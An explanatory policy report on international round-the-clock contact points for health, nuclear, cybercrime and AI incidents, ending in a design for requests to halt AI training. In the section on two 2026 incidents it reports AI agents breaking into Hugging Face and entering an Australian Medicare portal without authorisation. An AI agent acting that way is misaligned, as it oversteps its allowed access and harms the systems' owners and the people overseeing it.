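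Emails from the Western Pacific are weak evidence that states usually reported potential emergencies before WHO asked about them. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019) examined the mailbox of WHO's Manila office from September 2006 to January 2017 and found 89 notifications of potential emergencies and only 13 verification requests. But WHO often sent its questions through its country offices, and Li and Li point out that the mailbox did not capture these. Of the 89 notifications, 32 reported the arrival of H1N1 when every government was looking for it. A notification also does not prove that the state reported the event before newspapers did.

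In 2025, WHO assessed 472 events worldwide and sent 255 verification requests. If each request concerned a different event, WHO had to seek verification for 54% of the events. It substantiated 396 of the 472, and the rest, about one in six, were ruled out or could not be confirmed. A focal point is useful even when it only shows that a rumour is false.

Almost nothing is public about the events that focal points hear of and decide not to pass on. In *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, Talwar and Kirk (2026) note that it is unclear what kinds of events reach these offices and how staff decide whether to notify WHO. An event that a focal point wrongly dismisses and no journalist notices appears in none of these counts.

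The Manila emails show that focal points use the network heavily for other purposes. Li and Li counted 273 events in which focal points dealt with each other, 53 of them about tuberculosis and 29 about measles, typically to pass on news of an infected traveller. These exchanges show that the contact addresses work, but not how a focal point behaves when its news could lead to a border closure.

In the Manila records, 8 of the 13 verification requests (62%) had evidence of a reply within 24 hours, almost exactly the worldwide rate in 2025. With so few requests, the true regional rate could have been anywhere from about 35% to 82%, so the match may be luck and is not evidence of improvement.

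### Reluctant governments and weak offices

One reading of this record is that the focal points mostly did their job and governments withheld the information. The best evidence comes from China. On 31 March 2013 its scientists confirmed a new bird flu virus, H7N9, in people. China notified WHO the next day, according to Li and Li, and WHO posted the news for all states within hours. China then sent updates daily for the rest of that season. Its office had therefore shown that it could work very fast, yet China took until 3 January 2020 to answer a question about Wuhan. The event was different, and perhaps the political climate was too. Better telephones or more night staff would not change either.

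A government can easily stay silent about an outbreak when its focal point lacks authority. If the focal point needs clearance for everything of substance, a minister can hide one by leaving a draft unsigned, without ordering anyone to lie. Halabi distinguished between states that are unable to report and states that are unwilling, and quoted a focal point who had told researchers that "all public health emergencies are political". The WHO in Geneva struggles to tell the two kinds of state apart, because both reply late.

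Governments with nothing to hide also make concealment harder to detect when they reply late. Suppose that 5% of verification requests touch on something a government wants to conceal, and that governments always miss the deadline on those. If they also miss it on 39% of the other requests, roughly the rate in 2025, a late reply has only about a 12% chance of involving concealment. If they missed it on only 5% of the others, that chance would be about 51%, and WHO would have good reason to start contacting other sources.

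A government determined to stay silent can overrule even a strong focal point, whatever the law says, and information that a city keeps from the capital never reaches the focal point. In the cases here, stronger focal points might have saved about ten days in Guinea and a day or two in January 2020. The longer delays came from unrecognised outbreaks, political decisions and WHO's own caution. A focal point's authority to act matters most when the government is undecided, because it can then send a provisional message before senior officials decide whether they want it sent.

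WHO could detect unusual silence more easily if it recorded each state's response times as well as a world average. A focal point that normally replies in six hours and suddenly takes three days is more worrying than one that always takes three days. Measuring these times requires a complete record of both questions and answers, but Li and Li found that the Manila office did not systematically archive the emails it sent.

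## How nuclear contact points performed in real accidents

Nuclear contact points handle real accidents much less often than National Focal Points handle outbreaks. The most serious accident since Chernobyl began on Friday 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on Japan's north-east coast run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

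### Fukushima, March 2011

The IAEA's emergency staff learned of the danger from colleagues at the agency's seismic safety centre, who warned the manager on call at 06:42 UTC of possible damage at four Japanese plants. In the same minute, 15:42 in Japan, TEPCO first told Japanese officials that Fukushima Daiichi had lost power, according to the Government of Japan. These times come from the IAEA's 2015 technical volume *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* and from Japanese records.

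| UTC | In Japan | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:46 | 14:46 | The earthquake strikes and the operating reactors shut down automatically |
| 06:36 | 15:36 | The tsunami floods Fukushima Daiichi |
| 06:42 | 15:42 | TEPCO reports the loss of power. In Vienna, the seismic centre alerts the on-call manager |
| 07:21 | 16:21 | The IAEA reaches Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), an official contact point |
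| 07:45 | 16:45 | TEPCO reports that it cannot inject cooling water |
| 08:06 | 17:06 | The IAEA posts a first alert for all states |
| 08:45 | 17:45 | NISA's first message arrives and mentions only the Onagawa plant |
| 09:45 | 18:45 | NISA's second message mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 10:03 | 19:03 | Japan declares a nuclear emergency |
| 12:23 | 21:23 | Japan orders evacuation within three kilometres |

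The IAEA reached Japan's contact point, NISA, 95 minutes after one of the strongest earthquakes ever recorded and 39 minutes after the IAEA's manager heard of it. In 2011, the IAEA's own centre did not normally have staff on site around the clock. A United Nations security control room took incoming messages, and specialists were on call.

NISA's messages lagged behind what Japanese officials knew. Its message naming Fukushima Daiichi came exactly two hours after TEPCO said it could not inject water, so it would just have met the two-hour limit in today's manual. The delay was three hours if counted from the loss of power.

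The public had to wait longer for details. The table compares three Japanese events with the first mention of each in the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011).

| Event | Time in Japan's records (UTC) | Time in the public log (UTC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power | 06:42 | 19:30 | 12 h 48 min |
| The government declares a nuclear emergency | 10:03 | 19:30 | 9 h 27 min |
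| The government orders evacuation within 3 km | 12:23 | 16:55 | 4 h 32 min |

Contact points may have learned some of this sooner, because the IAEA posted a NISA press release on its restricted website at 10:20. But the agency does not seem to have known much more than it published. At 08:30 it logged a Japanese report that the four nearest plants had safely shut down. The chain reactions had stopped, but Fukushima Daiichi could no longer cool its fuel. At 11:45, five hours after TEPCO's first notice, the IAEA was still asking about power supplies.

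The main reason was that the contact point was separate from the office that held the information. Japan had registered four bodies with the IAEA, including a division of the foreign ministry as its round-the-clock National Warning Point. It then ran its response from an unregistered headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office. The headquarters was publishing information that other countries needed, but did not at first send it to the IAEA. Much of what the IAEA did receive was the Prime Minister's press releases in Japanese, which its staff translated themselves rather than wait for official translations. The IAEA also found that NISA did not seem familiar enough with the reporting procedures.

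The health ministry, which was not an IAEA contact point, used Japan's National Focal Point to notify WHO's regional office within a few hours. WHO then informed the region's focal points. A government that had linked its two contact points could have used one to fill gaps in the other.

The 08:06 alert required each state to acknowledge reading it. Many did not, so the IAEA had to follow up by telephone. The first state to ask about the safety of Japan's reactors wrote at 08:56, and the agency began answering such questions at 15:00.

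On Tuesday 15 March, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General and himself a Japanese diplomat, said publicly, "We need more information, more details", as *IAEA wants faster information from Japan* reported. Two days later he flew to Tokyo, where he told Prime Minister Naoto Kan that other countries wanted more detail, and Kan promised to disclose more, according to BusinessGhana's *IAEA chief urges Japan to provide more info on nuke plant*. The agency also posted liaison officers in Tokyo to work with NISA. The IAEA (2011) told its Board in June that it had received more than 950 messages from Japan, and in a later technical volume it credited the visit and the liaison officers with improving communication. The link had been open since the first afternoon, but fixing its problems therefore took a week and a meeting with the head of government.

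Japan also mostly bypassed the international system for requesting help. It formally asked the United States for assistance on the day of the earthquake, but asked the IAEA only on 15 March, four days after the agency's first offer. It never invoked the Assistance Convention.

### What changed after Fukushima

The IAEA replaced its restricted website with USIE in June 2011 and replaced its communication manual a year later. The larger change was to the agency's role, which in 2011 included passing on verified facts but not forecasting how the accident might develop. According to the IAEA, member states unanimously adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that asked the agency to provide such forecasts and analyze the possible consequences. In 2013 they confirmed that this role covered all nuclear and radiological emergencies.

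An agency that can analyse reactor data depends less on the state's own account, but it still needs the data. The technical volume advised states to keep their lists of contact points current and to train more on the two conventions. That would help with NISA's unfamiliarity with the procedures. It would help less with the gap between the contact point and the Prime Minister's Office, which opened because the government reorganised itself during the crisis. Such changes can make an accurate list out of date within a day.

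### The ruthenium cloud, autumn 2017

Monitoring stations in Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission that hospitals also use to treat eye tumours, on 29 September 2017. Safecast, a volunteer network that measures radiation, describes what followed in *About that radioactive plume of Ru-106* (2017). Austria and Norway reported the substance on 3 October. On 8 October, Germany's radiation protection office named the southern Urals in Russia as the likely origin. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, denied any release and said radiation around all its plants was normal.

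Once alerted, the IAEA asked all its member states for measurements, according to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French regulator ASN. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 36 countries replied, about a fifth of the members, though most of the others were far from the cloud. The agency gathered about 400 results, the highest from Bucharest, and sent contact points a summary on 13 October. The levels were harmless. A week of breathing the highest concentration found in Germany would have given a smaller dose than an hour of natural background radiation.

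The contact points did what the system asks of them, but the IAEA still could not locate the source of the cloud. Its summary, which leaked within a week, said this was impossible "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release".

Russia's office sent the IAEA results from six places, including one from Yekaterinburg, not far from the Mayak reprocessing plant in the Urals, that showed no ruthenium. On 21 November Russia confirmed that two stations within 100 kilometres of Mayak had recorded raised levels, but said the data did not establish the source. These readings were the most important information missing from Russia's reply to the IAEA, and it is unknown whether officials withheld them in October or had not yet collected them.

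The law gave other states little power to demand information. Even if the cloud came from Mayak, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify because the cloud was too weak to matter for another state's safety. The French radiation institute IRSN estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels. France would have told people within a few kilometres of such an accident to shelter or leave, but those people would have been inside the country where it happened. The Convention's duty to answer follow-up questions also applies only to a state that has already notified, whereas WHO can send a verification request to a government that has reported nothing.

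Russia then set up a commission with foreign experts. According to IRSN (2018), the commission agreed that the release was significant, ruled out a satellite or medical source, and considered an accident during the treatment of spent fuel plausible, but the site remained uncertain. After a second meeting in April 2018, Sweden's regulator said that the data could not confirm any of the suspected causes (Dalton, 2018, *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*). ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted the lack of a joint conclusion and kept to its own analysis of the likely source. A study reported in World Nuclear News' *Very Small Quantities of Ruthenium-106 were Detected in Several European Countries* (2020) found that the most likely source was a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, where Russia had still reported no accident.

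The monitoring stations helped the IAEA by making the event impossible to hide and narrowing down its origin, roughly as newspapers and websites do for WHO. But nobody could make a government admit to it. Safecast concluded that nuclear safety runs "essentially on the honor system".

### Ukraine, 2022

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion, and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant on 4 March. Ukraine's regulator immediately told the IAEA about each seizure. It continued to report almost daily during the war, and the agency based its public updates largely on those reports.

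In 2022, Ukraine's nuclear regulator had more trouble reaching its own plants than reaching the IAEA. On 6 March it told the IAEA that telephone lines, email and fax at Zaporizhzhia no longer worked, leaving only poor-quality mobile calls. The plant's managers also needed a Russian commander's approval for technical decisions. On 10 March, a day after Chernobyl lost its outside power supply, the regulator lost direct contact with that site. Until contact resumed on 19 April, 40 days later, it relied on what plant managers elsewhere could tell it.

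Ukraine's contact point stayed reachable and responsive and had every reason to report what it knew, but it could no longer observe part of what it was reporting on. ConvEx-1 would not have revealed this problem because it checks only the communication link, and a test call from Vienna to Kyiv would have succeeded throughout.

Occupation also separated the office that reports on a plant from the people who control it. Russia claims the Zaporizhzhia plant as its own, and both governments send the IAEA their versions of events there, often blaming each other for the same shelling. In September 2022 the agency stationed experts at the plant, which gave it a source independent of both sides.

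### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Strikes that day damaged four buildings at the Esfahan complex, and a later attack hit six more, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025). On 22 June the United States struck three sites, including Fordow. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (4)* (2025) reported the same day that Iran's regulator had found no rise in radiation outside the three sites.

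The war interrupted the IAEA's inspections in Iran, but the country's nuclear regulator could still report safety information to the agency. Inspectors stayed in Iran but could not visit the sites, where they had last verified more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a few days before the first strikes. On 27 June the IAEA (2025) was still relying on what the regulator had told it when it assessed that the strikes had probably caused releases only inside the damaged facilities.

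Relying on the affected government's own reports is a weakness, because a government under attack might exaggerate the danger to embarrass its attackers or play it down to calm its own people. The regulator reported good news. Neighbouring countries' radiation monitors could have shown this to be wrong if a large cloud had escaped, but they could not have detected contamination confined to a building.

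Iran has no diplomatic relations with Israel or the United States, but both countries could learn from the IAEA in Vienna what Iran's regulator had reported. The main advantage of a central hub between enemies is that neither side has to call the other, accept its calls or be seen to trust it.

On 2 March 2026, with Iran again under attack, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board that its Incident and Emergency Centre had tried to reach Iran's regulator "with no response so far" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA*). He also mentioned that the conflict had limited communications (Bernama, 2026). The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, attributed the loss of contact to the attacks (*IAEA*, 2026).

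The IAEA fell back on satellite images and on radiation monitors in neighbouring countries, which showed nothing unusual. Grossi told the Board that he had no indication of damage to any nuclear facility. By the next morning the agency had images showing recent damage to entrance buildings at the underground enrichment plant at Natanz, though it expected no radiological consequences. With a working contact point, the IAEA might have learned of the damage before Grossi spoke.

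Broken equipment is the most likely explanation for the silence, but it could also have been deliberate. Iran had suspended its cooperation with the IAEA over inspections in July 2025, and the agency could not tell from silence alone whether a government had stopped talking or lost its lines. A state could reduce this ambiguity by agreeing on fallbacks beforehand, such as a satellite telephone or its permanent mission in Vienna. In 2011, Japan's mission relayed messages between the IAEA and offices that were not on the agency's list. A mission only helps if its diplomats can reach somebody at home who knows the facts.

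The cases are few, but who would be blamed seems a better guide to how openly a state reports than whether it is at war. Ukraine wanted the world to know the danger at its plants, and Iran had its own reasons to speak about attacks on its sites in 2025. Both governments were describing harm done by others. Russia was at peace with every country under the cloud in 2017, but a full report might have meant admitting to an accident of its own.

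### How little the record can prove

The IAEA's contact points have handled very few accidents of the kind the Early Notification Convention was written for. In the treaty's almost 40 years, neither the largest accident nor the best-known release of unknown origin has led to a notification under its compulsory article. The IAEA noted that Japan gave its information about Fukushima under Article 3, which covers voluntary reports. No state reported the 2017 release as its own.

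If each case in this section counts as one attempt by the IAEA to get an answer from a contact point, four attempts succeeded (Japan, Russia, Ukraine and Iran in 2025) and one failed (Iran in 2026). The true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99% if these cases were a random sample, but they include only events serious or strange enough to make the news, and three of the five happened in wartime.

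Smaller events add some evidence, but little about any individual office. The IAEA's *Prepared to Respond* reports that the Incident and Emergency Centre handles about 40 events a year and that there are over 270 national contact points. If each event led one contact point to send a report, the average office would send one about every seven years. At that rate, it would take some 400 years to record the 59 successes without a failure needed to show 95% reliability. The agency's exercises, roughly ten a year at all levels, will supply more evidence about an individual office than accidents do.

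Real alerts are more informative about the offices that receive them, because a single alert tests them all at once. The IAEA knew on 11 March 2011 which states had not acknowledged its message, since it had to telephone them, but its public account gives their number only as "many". The number, broken down by local time, would be among the most useful figures the network could publish. The alert went out at 08:06 UTC, just after nine in the morning in Vienna and just after three in the morning in Washington, so the breakdown would show whether it was night in most of the states that had not acknowledged it.

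## Contact networks for cyber and AI incidents

Police forces have run a round-the-clock contact network for computer crime since 1998, and they use it in ordinary casework as well as in emergencies. The records that identify an attacker may be on a server in another country and can be deleted quickly, so investigators can't wait weeks for a formal request to pass between justice ministries. AI incidents resemble computer crime more than they resemble outbreaks or reactor accidents, because they can cross a border immediately and a private company usually holds the best evidence of what happened.

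### The Budapest network

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Article 35 obliges each party to name a point of contact, available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, that gives other parties immediate help with investigations. The negotiators copied the idea from a network the G8 countries had set up in 1998. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, says in its briefing *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024) that no other network legally obliges its members to provide round-the-clock help with cybercrime and electronic evidence.

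A contact point must give technical and legal advice and help to preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects. Where national law allows, it carries out these tasks itself.

The network's most useful power is preservation, which lets a contact point ask its counterpart abroad to make a company keep specified data that it might otherwise delete. The company does not hand over the data yet, but it must keep it for at least 60 days, which gives the requesting country time to send a formal request. A state may refuse if the case is political or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Health and nuclear contact points have no comparable power.

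The network had contact points in 81 countries in November 2025, up from 68 in June 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025). Most are in the police (68) or prosecution services (19), and 13 countries have more than one. The Council of Europe's list of members includes the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, but not China, India or Russia.

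The fullest public account of how these offices work is still the Council of Europe's *The functioning of 24/7 points of contact for cybercrime* (2009), which draws on a questionnaire answered by 14 contact points and lists the powers and hours of 11 of them. All 11 said they could order preservation, but the paper also names two of them, Italy and the Netherlands, among the countries where a prosecutor or judge must first approve the order. Perhaps those offices counted the power as theirs because they could usually get approval.

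Only Lithuania's office was open around the clock. The Netherlands had officers on call, the United States had a duty attorney, and Norway had a police desk that took calls and phoned the specialists. Spain said it could receive emails at any time, which does not show that anyone was on duty to read them. Some contact points used personal web-based email accounts, and test messages to others bounced. One body did not know that its government had named it as the contact point. The network then had 22 offices under the Convention, so these failings may no longer be typical.

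### Ping results

Twice a year the Council of Europe sends every contact point a short test message, known as a ping, and times the replies. It has published detailed results for two tests in *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2023 and 2024). In both tests, it counted replies from 68 countries.

| Replied within | 7 June 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
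| 30 minutes | 35 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| Last reply | Between 3 and 6 days | Between 24 and 30 hours |

These figures are better than those the health regime publishes because they include response times. More than half the offices answer within an hour, and about one in ten takes longer than a day. The slowest offices improved between the two tests, while the number replying within an hour fell by four, which may be chance.

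In the averages published for February 2024, the fastest 38 offices took 17 minutes and the fastest 60 took 2 hours 20 minutes, so the other 22 of those 60 averaged about six hours. That is roughly what one would expect if the message arrived at night and somebody read it on getting to work, but this is a guess, because the published results don't include what time the ping was sent.

The 2023 test checked email addresses, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024). In Exercise Crystal, WHO reached far more offices by email than by telephone, and a cybercrime contact point that answers email within 12 hours might also miss a call at night. The same meeting report states that every country replied to the June 2023 test within 30 hours. The slides presented less than three weeks after that test show the last reply arriving after three to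 six days, so the report has probably confused the two tests.

Pinging also helps correct the directory, as ten countries (about 15% of those tested), including France, Brazil and Sweden, updated their contact details during or after the February 2024 test. The slides for November 2025 and June 2026 cover membership and training but include no ping results, so it is unclear whether the 13 newer members answer as quickly as the others.

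Police officers who could use the network often know little about it. Eurojust cites a 2023 survey of EU law enforcement officers in which a third said their department had sent requests through the network and 40% did not know whether it had.

The network will also have more to do under a protocol that opened for signature in 2022, which lets contact points handle emergency requests for data held by a company abroad without the usual formal request between governments. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records that the parties were still encouraging one another to ratify the protocol, and that they asked contact points to consider whether they needed more capacity. According to the report, the project that supports the committee will run out of money by January 2027.

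### The UN directory

The United Nations keeps a second, looser list for cyber incidents that may cause trouble between governments. Expert groups proposed a directory of national contacts in 2013 and 2015, according to *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reported that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs invited states to nominate contacts in January 2024 and opened the directory that May, when 92 had done so. A later Digital Watch summary of UN talks put membership at 116 countries, or 60% of the UN's members, with nearly 300 contacts, an average of between two and three per country.

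Joining the directory is voluntary, and no treaty obliges a listed contact to answer at any hour or to act after answering. The directory's advantage is that every UN member can join, including China and Russia. Its contacts are diplomats and technical agencies, who are better placed than police to calm a dispute over who attacked whom.

The UN office planned its first ping test for June 2024, and one of its officials, Catherine Priceman, reported a successful one that December. The office also announced a simulation exercise late in the year. Before this directory opened, UNIDIR (2023) had studied existing ones, found that only a few secretariats ran ping tests, and advised asking states for updates regularly.

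At the United Nations, Vanuatu's delegate supported the directory but said that small administrations run all these channels "often through the same handful of officials". The country joined the Budapest network in 2025 and also has a National Focal Point for health. Vanuatu asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose, and argued that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". The 2024 meeting of the Budapest network had recommended that a country in several cybercrime networks assign the same staff to all of them. That saves money but leaves too few people if two emergencies happen at once.

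Neither cyber network covers a decision to halt a company's computers. The Budapest network can make a company keep data but cannot make it stop running its computers. A diplomat could use the UN directory to ask for a halt, but the recipient would have no agreed procedure to follow.

### What exists for AI

As of December 2026, the arrangements for AI consist of one planned channel between two governments, several laws that require companies to report to a regulator, and a research network.

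| Arrangement | Who informs whom | Time limit | Staffed at all hours | Covers a halt in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Each government warns the other | None known | Not announced | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers tell the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No such duty | No, but the Commission can restrict sales |
| California | Developers tell the state emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No such duty for AI reports | No |
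| New York, from January 2027 | Developers tell the state | 72 hours | No such duty | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes share tests and research | None | No such duty | No |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the next day that the dialogue would meet by November.

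On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a gala in New York that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed". Neither government appears to have named the office that will answer it.

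The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more calls, most of them minor, which would give the officials on duty regular practice using the line. Chan's would produce very few, so officials might have to use the line for the first time during a serious incident.

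Triolo also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A technical desk can judge whether a report makes sense but may have no way to reach a president quickly, so the channel would need both the desk and a fixed route to the leaders.

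Each government first has to hear about incidents itself. Triolo called domestic reporting rules the necessary first step, and Lee and Hedlin argue in an October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that neither country's leading companies currently supply this information. No US federal rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills to create one have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadlines for telling a regulator.

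China has a different problem. Its government has wide powers over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin count at least four bodies that share supervision of AI, with no single specialised agency. An American official who called one of them might reach someone who had to find out which of the others knew the facts. The IAEA had a similar problem with Japan in 2011.

The channel is for warnings, and no published description of it covers a decision to halt. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, so duty officers have no text to apply.

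### What companies must report, and how fast

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, the first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. This is the strongest power in any of these laws, but withdrawing a model would not stop the developer from training its successor elsewhere.

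California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, mostly covering events that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe. The rest covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The Office of Emergency Services already runs a 24-hour warning centre for earthquakes and chemical spills, but the law does not require AI reports to go there.

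New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the shortest ordinary reporting limit of the three, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

In all three places the report goes to a domestic or EU regulator. None of the laws sets a deadline for that regulator to tell a foreign government, the step the health and nuclear treaties were written to secure. A company could therefore comply fully while the affected country's government heard nothing. The reporting deadlines also start only when the company itself learns of the incident.

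Ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, formed an international network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024 to carry out joint testing and research. China is not a member. The network's founding aims do not include running a round-the-clock contact line.

Money is a constraint but probably not the main one. Lee and Hedlin put the American institute's annual budget at $15 million and the British one's at almost $90 million. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, keeping one person on duty at all hours would cost about $1.1 million a year, or 7% of the American budget and just over 1% of the British one.

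### Two incidents in 2026

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, was broken into from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI traced it to its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

A contact point could have helped during the four days from disclosure to tracing, but not before disclosure, because Hugging Face first had to notice and understand the break-in. An office with the duty number of every large AI developer could have asked each of them on 16 July whether its systems were responsible. If the developers had owed a reply within 24 hours, as states do when WHO sends a verification request, OpenAI's answer would have been due on 17 July, three days before the break-in was traced.

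That is the most a contact point could have saved. A developer that has not yet searched its own records will honestly answer "not as far as we know", and a quick wrong answer might have sent investigators elsewhere. The announcement was public, so every developer could already have started looking. A contact point would have added an obligation to look by a deadline. Contact between governments would not have helped the tracing, since both companies are headquartered in the United States.

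The reporting laws would not have sped things up either. Under the EU code, for example, the five-day period for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would not have begun until 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved. A government that wanted the responsible system stopped on 16 July would not have known which company to call.

The other case crossed a border, and reporting it took much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

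The two dates do not show how much of that time passed before OpenAI knew. This matters because a contact point can only speed up what happens afterwards. If a company had 72 hours to tell a contact point in its own country, as in New York's law, and the contact point had another 24 hours to tell the affected state, as in the health regime, Australia would have heard within four days of the company's discovery.

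| If OpenAI had first known on | Australia would have heard by | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 22 June | 80 |
| 20 July | 24 July | 48 |
| 6 September | 10 September | 0 |

The middle date is only an example, but by then OpenAI was examining what its agents had done at Hugging Face. If the discovery came as late as September, a telephone line would not have helped, and the remedy is for companies to monitor their agents more closely.

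Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest network, so on 18 June an American duty attorney could have written to the Australian police within minutes. But the attorney would first have had to hear from the company, and no federal rule specifically required the company to report. The exchange between the 24-hour contact points might not have gone smoothly either. An American official would have been telling an ally that an American company's product had entered a government health system, and in the nuclear cases governments were least open about harm for which they might be blamed. If companies had to notify the affected country's contact point directly, with a copy to their own government, the warning would no longer depend on an official passing it on.

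Australia also needed the report before its police could use the network to have OpenAI's records preserved, because they had to have something to investigate. If a company in OpenAI's position kept its logs for 60 days, the entries for 18 June would have been deleted on 17 August, 24 days before the government received the report.

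## Designing contact points for a decision to halt AI training

Researchers have published several plans for stopping large AI training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models and can last for months. The plans cover what should stop in more detail than who would receive the call to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic a run performs, and place runs above 10²² under an international technical body. That body could order a pause to a run, or to a whole class of runs, if monitoring found worrying capabilities.

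The draft's deadlines mostly concern inspections and disputes. A state must open a suspect site within 24 hours after the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection. A state accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council decides by consensus and starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Hotlines appear only in the appendices, among steps governments could take before a treaty exists. The articles on training, inspections and disputes do not oblige a state to keep an office open at night. Perhaps such an office is unnecessary, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site to approve any monitored run and could pass on an order to pause. But that system would take years to build, and governments might decide to halt specified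 AI training before then.

Other proposals focus on either how to halt training or how governments should communicate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines earlier ideas for limiting large runs into a "Compute Pause Button". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open how governments should escalate when they suspect a violation. Lawfare published a proposal for a US-Chinese agreement on AI incidents, modelled on a 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, under which each side might also announce major training runs. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports a plan for national AI safety authorities to agree on incident reports, tripwires and contingency plans.

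The political proposals are less detailed. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration asking governments to report serious AI incidents to one another, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. They also wanted the UN to consider a body that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed. Their own planned channel is for warnings, and the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not specify which office will answer it. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents", so the two governments would have to agree on a term before they could use a shared reporting form.

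None of these provisions names an office that must be ready at any hour to take a request to stop training and see it through. The design that follows is therefore inferred from the health, nuclear and cybercrime networks, and its time limits and probabilities are illustrative.

### What a halt request asks for

A government that receives a halt request has to decide whether to impose a loss on its own companies, partly on a foreign government's word. A verification request from WHO only requires it to supply facts, and a nuclear alert gives it time to prepare. A duty officer who knows the facts can answer WHO from her desk, but she can't stop a training run. She has to pass the request to someone with the power to order a halt, and it then has to reach the developer and the data centre operator. Confirmation has to come back by the same route, as does permission to restart at a later date.

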